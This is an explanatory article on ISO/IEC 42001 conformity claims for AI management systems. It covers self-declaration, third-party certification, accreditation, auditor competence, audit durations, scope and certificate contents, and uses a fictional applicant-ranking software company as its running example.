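# Self-declared conformity and accredited certification for AI management standards

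## What it means to declare, certify or accredit conformity

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations govern their work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. According to ISO's catalogue page, *Information technology* (2023), it was the world's first AI management system standard. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it, whatever its size. The European standards body CEN took over the text unchanged in March 2026.

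An organisation that adopts the standard can say so itself, in anything from a signed declaration to a line on its website, or it can pay an outside firm to audit it and issue a certificate. An accreditation body may or may not have checked that the outside firm is competent to do this. Buyers may take any of these statements as a sign that a company handles AI with care. Most of the evidence on whether they should comes from older standards on information security, workplace safety and pollution, because AI certificates are new and hardly anyone has studied their effects. The claims sound alike but differ a good deal in who vouches for them, so readers need to know the terms before they can interpret the evidence.

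### Who makes the statement

ISO and IEC define the terms used in conformity assessment in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation. The object can be almost anything, such as a product, process, person or organisation. ISO/IEC 17000 does not define "conformity" itself, but ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the fulfilment of a requirement.

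Conformity assessment follows a fixed order. The first step is to gather information about the object, usually through an audit if the object is a management system. The next steps are to review whether that information is good enough, decide whether it shows that the object meets the requirements, and issue a statement. ISO and IEC call this last step attestation, and the name for the statement depends on who issues it.

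A first party is the organisation that provides the object, or that is the object. If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audit and controls the consultant's work, the audit still counts as first-party. A second party is a person or organisation with a user's interest in the object, such as a customer, a purchasing agency, a consumer group or a regulator acting for the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. First-party attestation is called "declaration" and third-party attestation is called "certification". Second-party attestation has no special name, although large buyers do audit their suppliers.

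"Independent" here means free from another organisation's control or authority, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. Fees alone do not remove that independence, so a certifier can depend on income from the firms it audits and still count as a third party. Impartiality is a separate idea. It means objectivity about the outcome of the assessment, which ISO/IEC 17000 explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certifier could be formally independent and still have reasons to be lenient with a client.

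Accreditation is meant to address that worry by assessing the certifier. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC 17000 definition of accreditation as a third-party attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in "performing specific conformity assessment activities". Because accreditation covers only specific activities, a certifier may hold it for one standard but not another. The accreditation body does not itself assess the certifier's clients.

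Certifiers generally do not need accreditation. ISO tells organisations choosing a certifier that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the choice to the certifier but strongly recommends following ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. (ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.) *What is certification*, a page from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), says that accreditation is voluntary in most countries. A new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has since taken over IAF's role. An unaccredited certificate is therefore still a certificate in the ISO/IEC 17000 sense, provided the issuer is a third party.

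A claim of accreditation should also name the accreditation body, because that body's authority can come from a government, from contracts or simply from acceptance in the market. ISO itself does not certify anyone, so no company can accurately call itself "certified by ISO."

A statement of conformity conveys assurance that the object fulfils the requirements, but even a sound statement gives no contractual or other legal guarantee "of itself", according to ISO/IEC 17000. The assurance is also limited to the attestation's scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers.

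### The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO sorts management system standards into two types. Type A standards, which include ISO/IEC 42001, contain requirements, and an organisation can claim conformance if it has evidence that it meets them. Type B standards contain only guidance, so an organisation cannot claim conformance with them or be certified against them.

The requirements of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same plan as ISO's standards for quality and information security. Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to work out its role towards each AI system (developer, provider, user and so on), identify stakeholders and set the boundary of its management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk, and clause 7 covers resources,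 competence, awareness, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned, clause 9 to monitor the results, audit itself and hold a management review, and clause 10 to correct failures and remove their causes. In the repeating cycle that ISO calls plan-do-check-act, clauses 4 to 7 are roughly the planning, clause 8 the doing, clause 9 the checking and clause 10 the acting.

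The risk work in clause 6 is the core of the standard. Pellworth, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. It must first set criteria that separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. It then needs an assessment process that would give consistent and comparable results if repeated. For each risk, such as the software marking down applicants with career breaks, Pellworth estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges the likelihood where it can, and determines the level of risk. It compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

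Treatment means choosing controls, the measures that maintain or change a risk. ISO/IEC (2023) has the organisation decide which controls it needs and only then compare them with the reference list in Annex A, to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. That list holds 38 controls under nine objectives, by the count of Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison of the main AI governance instruments. The nine groups cover:

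- AI policies
- internal roles and responsibilities
- resources such as data, tools, computing and staff
- assessment of impacts
- the life cycle of an AI system, from its specification to its event logs
- data quality and provenance
- information for users and other outsiders, including news of incidents
- responsible use
- suppliers and customers

Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice.

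Pellworth does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, a document that lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It may exclude a control if, for example, it judged the control unnecessary in its own risk assessment. It can also add controls of its own. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. According to a note to the standard's definition of "control", controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

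The AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. It overlaps with the risk assessment, and Pellworth may use its results there. But the risk assessment starts from the organisation's own AI objectives and what might help or hinder them, whereas the impact assessment starts from the people affected, in this case the applicants.

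The standard relies on the organisation to decide how much risk is too much. According to Dhiman, the definition of high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or, in the European Union, law. Two companies with the same software could set different criteria, accept different amounts of remaining risk and both conform.

### The object of the claim

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to establish, maintain and keep improving a management system, which consists of policies, objectives, roles and processes. A language model can neither meet nor fail these requirements, because it has no top management to adopt a policy and cannot hold an internal audit. Companies therefore make a mistake when they write, as they tend to, that "our model is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001", whatever they mean by "aligned".

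ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group concerned with AI standards, likewise states that conformity assessment applies to the management system. The FAQ therefore rules out certificates of individual competence, and a model cannot be certified for the same reason.

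The sentence could be read charitably as shorthand for "we built this model under a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001". That is at least a possible claim, and it would give some information about the model. Pellworth has to assess the risks of each AI system in scope, individually or in groups, so it should have records about the ranking software, and some Annex A controls cover testing and monitoring. An auditor may well look at those records, but will still conclude only whether Pellworth runs its processes as the standard requires, not whether the software itself passes.

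The object can also be smaller than the name on the certificate suggests. When an organisation is part of a larger entity, ISO/IEC 42001 uses "organisation" to mean only the part within the scope, and "top management" to mean whoever directs that part. The AIQI Consortium accepts that a single department can be the organisation. It also thinks a newly founded company might obtain certification before it is fully operational, if it has the policies and procedures and can show evidence of them. Such a certificate could provide little evidence of a track record.

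### Declaring conformity formally

A self-declaration can follow a formal standard, ISO/IEC 17050, which has two parts and dates from 2004. The standard applies to any sector, and the declaration can cover a management system.

Under Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), a declaration is meant to assure readers that an identified object conforms to the requirements the declaration refers to, and to make clear who is responsible for the conformity and the declaration. The issuer may cite outside assessments, but doing so does not reduce its responsibility.

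Part 2, also titled *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2004), requires the issuer to keep and maintain its supporting documents so that a reader can trace them from the declaration. ISO and IEC suggest that making the documents available on request could help a declaration win acceptance, but this does not give the buyer a right to see them. Part 1 also allows declarations without such documents, since it refers to part 2 only for cases where supporting documents are "desirable, or necessary".

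For Pellworth, a formal declaration might read: "Pellworth Ltd declares that its management system for the design and support of its applicant-ranking software, at its Leeds office, fulfils the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001:2023." Pellworth would support it with a file containing the statement of applicability, the risk and impact assessments, the latest internal audit and the minutes of the management review. Pellworth produces all of this itself and may have assessed itself too leniently, but the declaration is still specific enough to be false. If the company has never held a management review, for example, the declaration is wrong and the people who issued it are answerable for it.

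Both parts of ISO/IEC 17050 deprecate the term "self-certification" because it can be confused with attestation by certification bodies. Businesses still use the term, and buyers should read it as "declaration".

The phrase "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" has no fixed meaning in conformity assessment vocabulary. A company using it might meet every requirement but have decided against paying for an audit, might have adopted only a dozen controls from Annex A, or might merely have read the standard and agreed with it. It is hard to think of a finding that would show the phrase to be false, which is the main reason to give it little weight until the company says more.

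### A framework with nothing to certify

For some documents, though, "aligned with" is about the strongest claim a company can honestly make. The best-known such document in AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 and is now revising. This voluntary guidance sets out desirable outcomes under four functions: Govern (policies and accountability), Map (understanding the context and possible impacts), Measure (testing and tracking) and Manage (acting on the results of the other three). Dhiman lists it as having no certification, so there is no accredited certificate for the framework itself, and a company that advertises one should explain the claim to its customers.

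The framework and the ISO/IEC standard address many of the same topics. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches each outcome in the framework to clauses and guidance in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One outcome under Measure requires an organisation to demonstrate that its AI system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. NIST matches this to the draft's clause on carrying out risk assessments and to its guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs. An organisation can do all of these things without showing that the system is safe. This example supports Dhiman's objection that crosswalks in general make instruments look interchangeable when they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they conceive of risk. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 may be useful evidence that a company has done much of the work the NIST framework describes, but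 it does not establish that the company has achieved the framework's outcomes.

### Four claims from one company

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy Pellworth's ranking software, and that Pellworth's sales material could contain any one of four sentences.

| Pellworth's wording | What it asserts | Who checked | What the buyer can ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" | Nothing definite: all, some or none of the requirements | Possibly nobody | A list of the clauses Pellworth meets and those it doesn't, and the name of whoever decided |
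| "conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" | A management system meets the standard's requirements | Pellworth, or a consultant under its control | A formal declaration, the scope, the statement of applicability, the latest internal audit |
| "is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | The same, and an outside body has attested to it | The certifier, which may have no accreditation | The certificate, its issuer and scope, the statement of applicability, the standards the certifier works to |
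| "holds an accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001" | The same, and the certifier's accreditation covers this standard | The certifier; an accreditation body checked the certifier | All of that, plus the accreditation body's name and confirmation from a public database or from the body itself |

The second, third and fourth sentences make the same claim about Pellworth's management system, but they differ in how many organisations with something to lose have examined it. The first makes a different kind of claim. If Pellworth answers the hospital's questions with a spreadsheet that covers 20 of the 38 controls, "aligned with" may still be accurate, but "conforms to" is harder to defend. Pellworth may leave out controls from Annex A if it gives reasons, but it must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, and one of those is to justify leaving out the other 18 controls.

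With the third sentence, the hospital should read the certificate's scope first. A legitimate certificate might cover only Pellworth's customer-support department, which uses a chatbot, and exclude the engineers who build the ranking software the hospital is buying.

The fourth sentence is the easiest for an outsider to check. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs buyers to the certifier, the accreditation body or IAF CertSearch, a global database that includes only accredited certificates. If the hospital finds no entry for Pellworth, the certificate may still be genuine but unaccredited, so the hospital should then ask the certifier. It should also ask what the accreditation covers, because a certifier accredited for information security audits could sell Pellworth an AI certificate that falls outside that accreditation. If the claim is false, ISO directs complaints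 to the certifier first and offers to help the parties talk, without promising a resolution.

Pellworth can decline some of these requests. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and Pellworth will form its own view of what that means. The hospital can use its contract to require the documents or to secure the right to send its own auditors, which is called a second-party audit. Using the contract may be better anyway if the hospital mainly wants to know how the software treats a nurse returning from five years of caring for a parent. The hospital would need the impact assessment and the test results for the ranking software to find that out, and none of the four sentences entitles it to either.

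## What the rules require of certifiers, auditors and certificates

An accredited certificate is worth more than an unaccredited one mainly because the certifier has agreed to follow certain rules and an accreditation body checks that it does. How much more depends on what the rules require. The general rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose 2015 edition is still current (ISO, 2015), and the AI-specific ones are in ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) says ISO/IEC 42006 "ensures" that certifiers have the competence and rigour the work needs. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest AI certificates predate it. A project to adopt ISO/IEC 42006 as a European and German standard began in May 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

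India's national accreditation board, NABCB, lists both sets of clauses side by side in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form it issued in April 2026. A certifier that wants NABCB's accreditation for AI work must write beside each clause which of its own documents deals with it. The form is a good guide to the minimum an accredited audit must contain. A certifier without accreditation may work the same way, but no one requires it to.

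### From application to recertification

Pellworth, the fictional maker of applicant-ranking software, starts by applying to a certifier. It states the scope it wants, describes its sites, processes and staff, lists any outsourced work that affects conformity and names any consultant who helped build the management system. The certifier then checks whether it knows enough to plan an audit and is competent to carry one out. If it declines, it must give Pellworth its reasons. If it accepts, it draws up a programme for a three-year cycle and identifies Pellworth's role towards AI (producer, provider, customer or several of these), which affects the length of the audit.

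As the client, Pellworth learns the auditors' names in advance and can object to any of them, and the certifier must change the team if the objection is valid. The two sides agree the dates of routine audits beforehand, but certifiers may also carry out unannounced audits, for example to investigate a complaint. A guide normally accompanies each auditor. Pellworth's own staff can fill that role, but the rules forbid guides from influencing the audit.

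In stage 1, the certifier mostly reviews documents. It studies the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judges whether Pellworth is ready for the full audit. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, written by a certifier for its customers, describes a visit that usually takes two days and includes a review of the business context with top management. The auditors report any concerns that could become nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement, and Pellworth gets time to address them before stage 2.

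In stage 2 the auditors check whether Pellworth does what its documents describe. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they evaluate how effectively it has implemented the system and confirm that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The general standard lists interviews, observation, and review of documents and records as ways of gathering evidence, and permits others. The auditors work from samples, so they might pick three of the eleven software changes Pellworth made last year and ask for the impact assessment behind each. At the closing meeting they must tell Pellworth that they saw only a sample and that this makes their conclusions less certain. In *ISO 42001*, an auditor's account of early AI certifications, Sigman (2025) puts stage 1 at one or two days and stage 2 at one to three weeks.

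Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and to evidence. They may not suggest its cause or a solution, since that would be advice. Pellworth works out the cause and proposes a correction. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. If the nonconformity is minor, the certifier only has to accept Pellworth's plan for correcting it. A company can therefore receive a certificate before it has fixed known minor nonconformities. Outsiders will not normally learn of them, because the certifier must keep the audit report confidential.

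The people who carried out the audit cannot decide whether to grant the certificate. Whoever reviews their report must meet the same education and experience criteria as an auditor. The person who makes the final decision can have less specialized knowledge, provided a different employee did the review.

After that, surveillance audits take place at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. They always cover internal audits, management review, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes and the client's use of the certification mark, but they need not cover the whole system. Sigman describes them as abbreviated reviews that include a sample of the Annex A controls. If the auditors find no major nonconformity or other ground for suspension, the certifier can maintain the certificate on the team leader's conclusion alone, without the separate decision-maker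 otherwise required.

Between visits, Pellworth must promptly report anything that might affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The general standard's examples include changes of ownership, key staff, address, scope and major processes, but not a new model. If Pellworth retrained its ranking software the week after the auditors left and kept its procedures the same, it might reasonably conclude it had nothing to report. The auditors would have little to measure the new version against anyway. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers consistent performance when a company retrains a model.

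Recertification comes in the third year, before the certificate expires. The auditors assess all the requirements again and review performance during the cycle. A certifier must suspend a client that seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses to allow audits on time. If only part of the system fails, the certifier must remove that part from the certificate's scope, and the client keeps a certificate for the rest.

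### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 sets entry criteria for auditors, and NABCB reproduces them in full. An auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI systems. The clause does not make clear whether the AI year can be one of the four, or what counts as "related". The auditor must also have completed at least 24 hours of training that covered AI management audits.

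The candidate must also have spent at least ten audit days, or completed at least three full audits, as an auditor or trainee within the past five years, supervised by someone more experienced. These can be audits of any management system, and the standard gives quality and information security as examples. On a lenient reading, someone with three years in data protection, a year on an AI project, the training course and ten days of quality management audits could join the team that assesses Pellworth.

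Some knowledge has to be in every auditor's head, and some the team can share.

| Every auditor needs to know | The team needs to know between them |
|---|---|
| AI concepts, terms and life-cycle processes | AI technologies and algorithms, including machine learning, and software development processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the principles of auditing | All the Annex A controls and how to implement them |
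| The client's sector, its practices and its risks | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
| How organisations manage and govern AI, including roles and responsibilities | How to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system |

The team must also know the legal obligations that apply to AI. Letting members share the required knowledge is a sensible response to a real shortage, since one person may not have all the skills, according to a note in the standard. If the certifier sends a single auditor, that auditor must have everything in both columns. But most of the knowledge that bears directly on whether an AI system might hurt someone is in the right-hand column, which the team can share, so the auditor who interviews Pellworth's data scientists need not be the one who understands bias.

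The standard also does not specify how deep any of this knowledge must go. A table in the final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in January marks with an "X" each area in which the certifier has to define "the criteria and depth of knowledge and skills". The published text has the same rule. The certifier therefore decides how much knowledge of machine learning is enough.

A team that lacks some technical knowledge can bring in an expert, who works under an auditor's direction and may not act as an auditor. The rules are unclear about whether the expert's hours count towards the length of the audit. The general standard excludes them, while ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as covering the team "and potential technical experts on site". If the hours don't count, an expert is an extra cost, and a certifier competing on price has a reason to do without one. If they do count, the expert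 takes up time that the auditors would otherwise have.

Team leaders must also have taken an active part in all stages of at least three management system audits, and have experience of auditing under the supervision of someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people can have met that condition when the standard came out, so some transition rule was unavoidable. The rule lets three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, stand in for the three AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, which appears to mean until the end of 2027. As a result, an accredited team in late 2026 could consist entirely of people who had never taken part in an AI management audit.

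The years of work and hours of training that these criteria require are at best indirect signs that an auditor can judge AI risk. Suppose Pellworth tests its software on 500 old applications, 12 of them with career breaks, and rates the risk that the software marks down such applicants as "low". An auditor who just meets the criteria should be able to see that Pellworth ran the test, applied its own risk criteria and had the right manager sign the result. But 12 cases are far too few to rule out a moderate bias, and nothing in the criteria makes it likely that the auditor would notice.

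The criteria for auditors look adequate for auditing a process, but they are thin for second-guessing a technical judgement about risk. In their defence, a certifier does not rely on CVs alone, because it must have a competent evaluator watch new auditors at work before it authorises them and must keep monitoring them afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves it to the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor may not need to form a view of the risk itself. However, ISO/IEC 42006 makes it an objective of the audit to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls on the basis of its risk assessment, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some idea of whether the assessment is any good.

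### Keeping the certifier apart from its client

A certifier that had designed Pellworth's management system would be auditing its own work, so the general standard bans certifiers, and any entity they control, from offering management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that, for AI clients, this ban covers consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection and risk management. A certifier cannot serve as Pellworth's external data protection officer, for example. It also cannot recommend particular solutions for the management system, the AI systems or related products.

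The certifier also may not carry out the internal audits that ISO/IEC 42001 requires of Pellworth, even if it calls them "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach publicly available courses if it sticks to generic information. It may visit before the audit to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready, but it may not use the visit to justify a shorter audit.

The ban covers entities that the certifier controls, but the rules are more lenient for consultancies with other ties to it. A sister company under the same parent, for example, could fall outside the ban. If such a company has advised Pellworth, the general standard treats this as a significant threat to impartiality and recognises a two-year wait before certification as a way to deal with it. Individuals who have advised the client normally wait two years too. Certifiers and consultancies may not advertise that using them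 together makes certification easier, faster or cheaper.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard, allows a certifier to outsource some work, but ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits this for AI certification. The prohibition does not cover contracts with individual external auditors, because the general standard does not count these as outsourcing. A certifier may therefore still send a freelancer to audit Pellworth, provided that the freelancer has agreed to follow the certifier's policies and disclosed any past relationship with the company.

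ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to hold insurance or an equivalent that covers injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for harm that follows from a breach of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001 and does not extend to product liability. The general standard requires a certifier to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but under all these rules Pellworth still chooses and pays the certifier.

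### When a client withholds code or data

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work, because it is confidential or sensitive. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until they agree on access.

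So withholding the code does not by itself stop a company from getting a certificate, because the audit examines the company's management system. An auditor may be able to establish that Pellworth reviews its code and keeps records of the reviews without reading the code. But the person who decides whether the remaining evidence is adequate works for a firm that would lose a fee by refusing. Raw data is a harder case than code because a claim about data quality is difficult to check from a procedure alone.

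A buyer cannot easily find out what a client withheld, because NABCB's list of required certificate contents does not include that information. The hospital group considering Pellworth's software would have to ask Pellworth, and should probably do so in writing.

### How long the audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time. The certifier calculates the total number of days, starting from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. It can divide those days among its team but cannot reduce them. The AI figures below come from an account of the annex's table published by Sensiba, an audit firm, so a company budgeting for an audit should confirm them in the standard itself. The last column, included for comparison, comes from ISO/IEC (2007), the rules for certifiers of information security.

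| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several AI roles | Information security, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 | 13 |

Audit time is measured in auditor days, each equal to one auditor working for one day. When counting people in AI roles, Sensiba advises clients to include contractors and support staff, such as the IT team that maintains the system's infrastructure, and to convert part-time work into full-time equivalents. Suppose Pellworth employs 200 people, 40 of them in AI roles, which puts it in the second row. If the certificate covers only the ranking software, Pellworth counts as a producer and the audit takes 8.5 auditor days, or a little over four days for a team of two. Adding the customer-support chatbot to the scope would make Pellworth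 a user as well and raise the figure to 11.5. A company with the same headcount that only used someone else's ranking software would need 6.

The choice of column can therefore nearly double the length of the audit, and the boundaries between columns are not sharp. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, defines a producer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI. It lists developers, such as firms that design models, as a subcategory of producers, yet a developer with 40 people gets 6 days and a producer of the same size gets 8.5. A company that builds models and leaves deployment to its customers can argue for the shorter audit, even though much of the risk may originate in the model.

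For producers, the AI figures match the 2007 information security figures in these rows and in all the others that the two tables share. The drafters most likely borrowed them. In 2007 ISO and IEC said experience had shown the averages to be appropriate for security audits. AI management audits had barely begun when ISO/IEC 42006 went to press, so its figures cannot rest on much experience of how long such audits take. The two tables also count people differently. The security table counts everyone whose work relates to the scope, so a security audit of the whole of Pellworth would have started from 200 people and 14 days.

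Eight and a half days is 68 hours at eight hours a day. If the auditors divided that time equally among the seven clauses of requirements and the 38 controls in Annex A, each would get about an hour and a half, including time spent writing the report. Auditors don't divide their time equally, and Pellworth may have excluded some controls. But an hour and a half is enough to read a procedure, talk to the person in charge and look at a few records, with little time left for experiments.

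The 2007 security rules set yearly surveillance audits at about a third of the initial audit time and recertification at about two thirds. If AI certifiers use similar proportions, Pellworth's surveillance audits will take just under three auditor days in each of the next two years, and its recertification audit in the third year will take fewer than six.

Certifiers can also adjust the starting figure for complexity and other factors, and at least one came to treat the maximum reduction as normal. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, ruled on its method in *Question 48.4 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 20000-6* (2024). The certifier audited IT service management, where the rules cap reductions at 30%, and had built a tool that gave exactly 30% in 95% of cases. In the example, the client earned 20% off for an earlier certificate, 20% for a combined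 audit, 20% for identical activities on all shifts and 10% for relying little on third parties. Complex processes added back 10%, leaving a reduction of 60%, which the tool capped at 30%. European Accreditation rejected the method as not credible. A 30% reduction would bring Pellworth's 8.5 days down to about six.

### What the client decides

Pellworth sets the scope of its own certificate. One of ISOQAR's two sample scope statements covers the use of a cloud platform to validate and report sales and marketing data, "used exclusively by the tactical level operation managers" of two teams. That statement is honest, since readers can tell how little it covers.

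The certifier has some power over the scope. It must ensure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, that the risk assessment extends to the edges of the scope, and that the client has dealt with connections to services outside the boundary, such as a shared database. The audit report must include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate. These rules should prevent Pellworth from certifying its ranking software while leaving out the team that trains it, but they do not seem to stop it from certifying the support chatbot alone, because no clause requires a client to include its riskiest product.

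The client sets the objectives as well. One purpose of the audit is to determine whether the management system is effective, which under the general standard means whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its "specified objectives". ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the auditors should determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. If Pellworth aims to answer every applicant's complaint within ten days and does so, the auditors can record a success. If it has set no target for errors in the ranking itself, the auditors have no error target to hold it to. They could still object that the objectives do not fit Pellworth's policy, since their tasks include pointing out such inconsistencies.

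Auditors have to know the legal obligations that apply to AI, and they assess whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal duties. But a note in the general standard states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Auditors might ask how Pellworth keeps track of discrimination law and who is responsible for that, but they do not decide whether its software discriminates unlawfully.

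### What the certificate must state

A certificate must give the client's name and location, the standard and its edition, the certifier, the scope, the effective and expiry dates, and a unique code. The scope must not be described in a misleading or ambiguous way. For AI management systems, the certifier must also give the version of the statement of applicability, which is the client's list of controls. A buyer can ask for that version and check that Pellworth has not since replaced it with a shorter one.

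ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". Under the general standard, a client may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or refer to its certificate in a way that implies that the certifier has approved a product. The packaging may carry a statement that the company has a certified management system, if the statement names the company, the standard and the certifier. A company with an accredited certificate that says "Our model is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is therefore making a claim that its contract with the certifier has to forbid. The certifier is supposed to act on such claims, and its options range from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action.

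Companies that want a mark for an AI product need a different kind of scheme, under the product certification standard ISO/IEC 17065. According to ISO/IEC (2025), such a scheme can use an AI management certificate as one input among others "to avoid double tests".

### Whether anyone has to test the model

No clause that NABCB reproduces requires an auditor to run an AI system, give it test cases or measure its errors. The annexes of ISO/IEC 42006 don't require this either. They cover audit time, worked examples of calculating it and a template for certificates. ISOQAR's list of AI roles distinguishes an "AI auditor", who assesses conformance to standards, policies or legal requirements, from an "AI evaluator", who assesses how well AI systems perform.

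Information security certifiers also audit management systems, but their rules have given them more guidance than AI certifiers have. The 2007 rules included a table of security controls that marked where system testing was "possible" or "recommended", the latter meaning usually necessary. For example, testing was recommended to check that a company removes people's access rights when they leave. The same annex suggested that auditors attempt tasks that the controls are supposed to prevent. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2024), still has a similar annex, which was updated to match the newer list of security controls, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. It also has a clause on specific elements of the audit. An early contents list for ISO/IEC 42006, still visible in the marked-up draft from ISO/IEC, had a clause with the corresponding title for AI. The published standard has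 neither that clause nor an annex on reviewing controls.

The contrast is easy to overstate. The security annex is guidance, and "system testing" there means looking directly at settings and configurations, or at the results of testing tools, which can include the client's own. This is much less than a simulated attack. An AI version of the annex might have called for auditors to confirm that Pellworth's monitoring was switched on and recording, but not for them to measure bias.

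An auditor can go further, because the list of methods is open-ended. For example, the auditor could take a real application, add a five-year career break, run both versions through Pellworth's software and compare the rankings, which would take an afternoon. A hospital that wants to know whether anybody has done this should ask Pellworth for the stage 2 audit plan and its own test results, because the certificate won't show it.

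## Accreditation bodies and the public record of AI certificates

An accreditation body assesses a certifier much as the certifier assesses Pellworth. It reads the certifier's documents, visits its office, records nonconformities and, for a fee, decides whether to issue an accreditation certificate. It also sends observers to the certifier's audits, and they are usually the only outsiders, apart from the client, who see the auditors at work.

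The current edition of ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017) sets the rules for accreditation bodies. So far, the most important of these bodies for AI certificates are ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), RvA in the Netherlands and NABCB in India.

### How an accreditation body assesses a certifier

ISO/IEC 17011 gives accreditation bodies a fairly free choice of assessment methods, including document review, interviews, remote assessment and unannounced visits, but a body that decides not to watch the certifier at work has to justify that decision. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) sets out one procedure in full.

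ANAB first announces the application on its website and gives the public 30 days to comment. An assessor then compares the certifier's written procedures with the accreditation requirements. Before the office assessment, the certifier must have audited itself, held a management review and completed at least one client file, from the application to a draft certificate.

Next, ANAB watches the certifier carry out an entire initial audit, both stage 1 and stage 2, preferably at the same client, and reads the resulting report. It sends as many assessors as the certifier sends auditors. If Pellworth refused to let the assessors in, its certifier would have to remove ANAB's symbol from the certificate or withdraw the certificate, and no other certifier could give Pellworth an ANAB-accredited certificate to help it avoid the visit.

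The assessors only recommend. A separate committee decides, because ISO/IEC 17011 does not let the people who did the assessment grant the accreditation.

An accreditation lasts at most five years. ISO/IEC 17011 requires the accreditation body to assess a sample of the certifier's accredited activities at least every two years. ANAB normally visits the certifier's office every year and watches at least one audit a year for each standard. ANAB's lead assessor selects the audits, so the certifier cannot simply put forward its best client. But the auditors know when they are being watched, and the sample is small. If a certifier has 100 AI clients and ANAB attends one audit, it does not observe audits of the other 99 that year, although it may look at some of their files.

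ISO/IEC 17011 does not allow certifiers to suggest that the accreditation body has approved a client's management system, so an ANAB symbol on Pellworth's certificate shows only that ANAB has accredited the certifier.

Accreditation bodies collect fees from the certifiers they assess, so they are in the same awkward position as certifiers, who are paid by the firms they inspect. ISO/IEC 17011 doesn't change who pays, but it has sensible rules to address the problem, mostly by separating roles. An accreditation body may not sell certification or consultancy, must publish an impartiality policy, and must give interested parties a say without letting any one of them dominate.

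### When a certifier falls short

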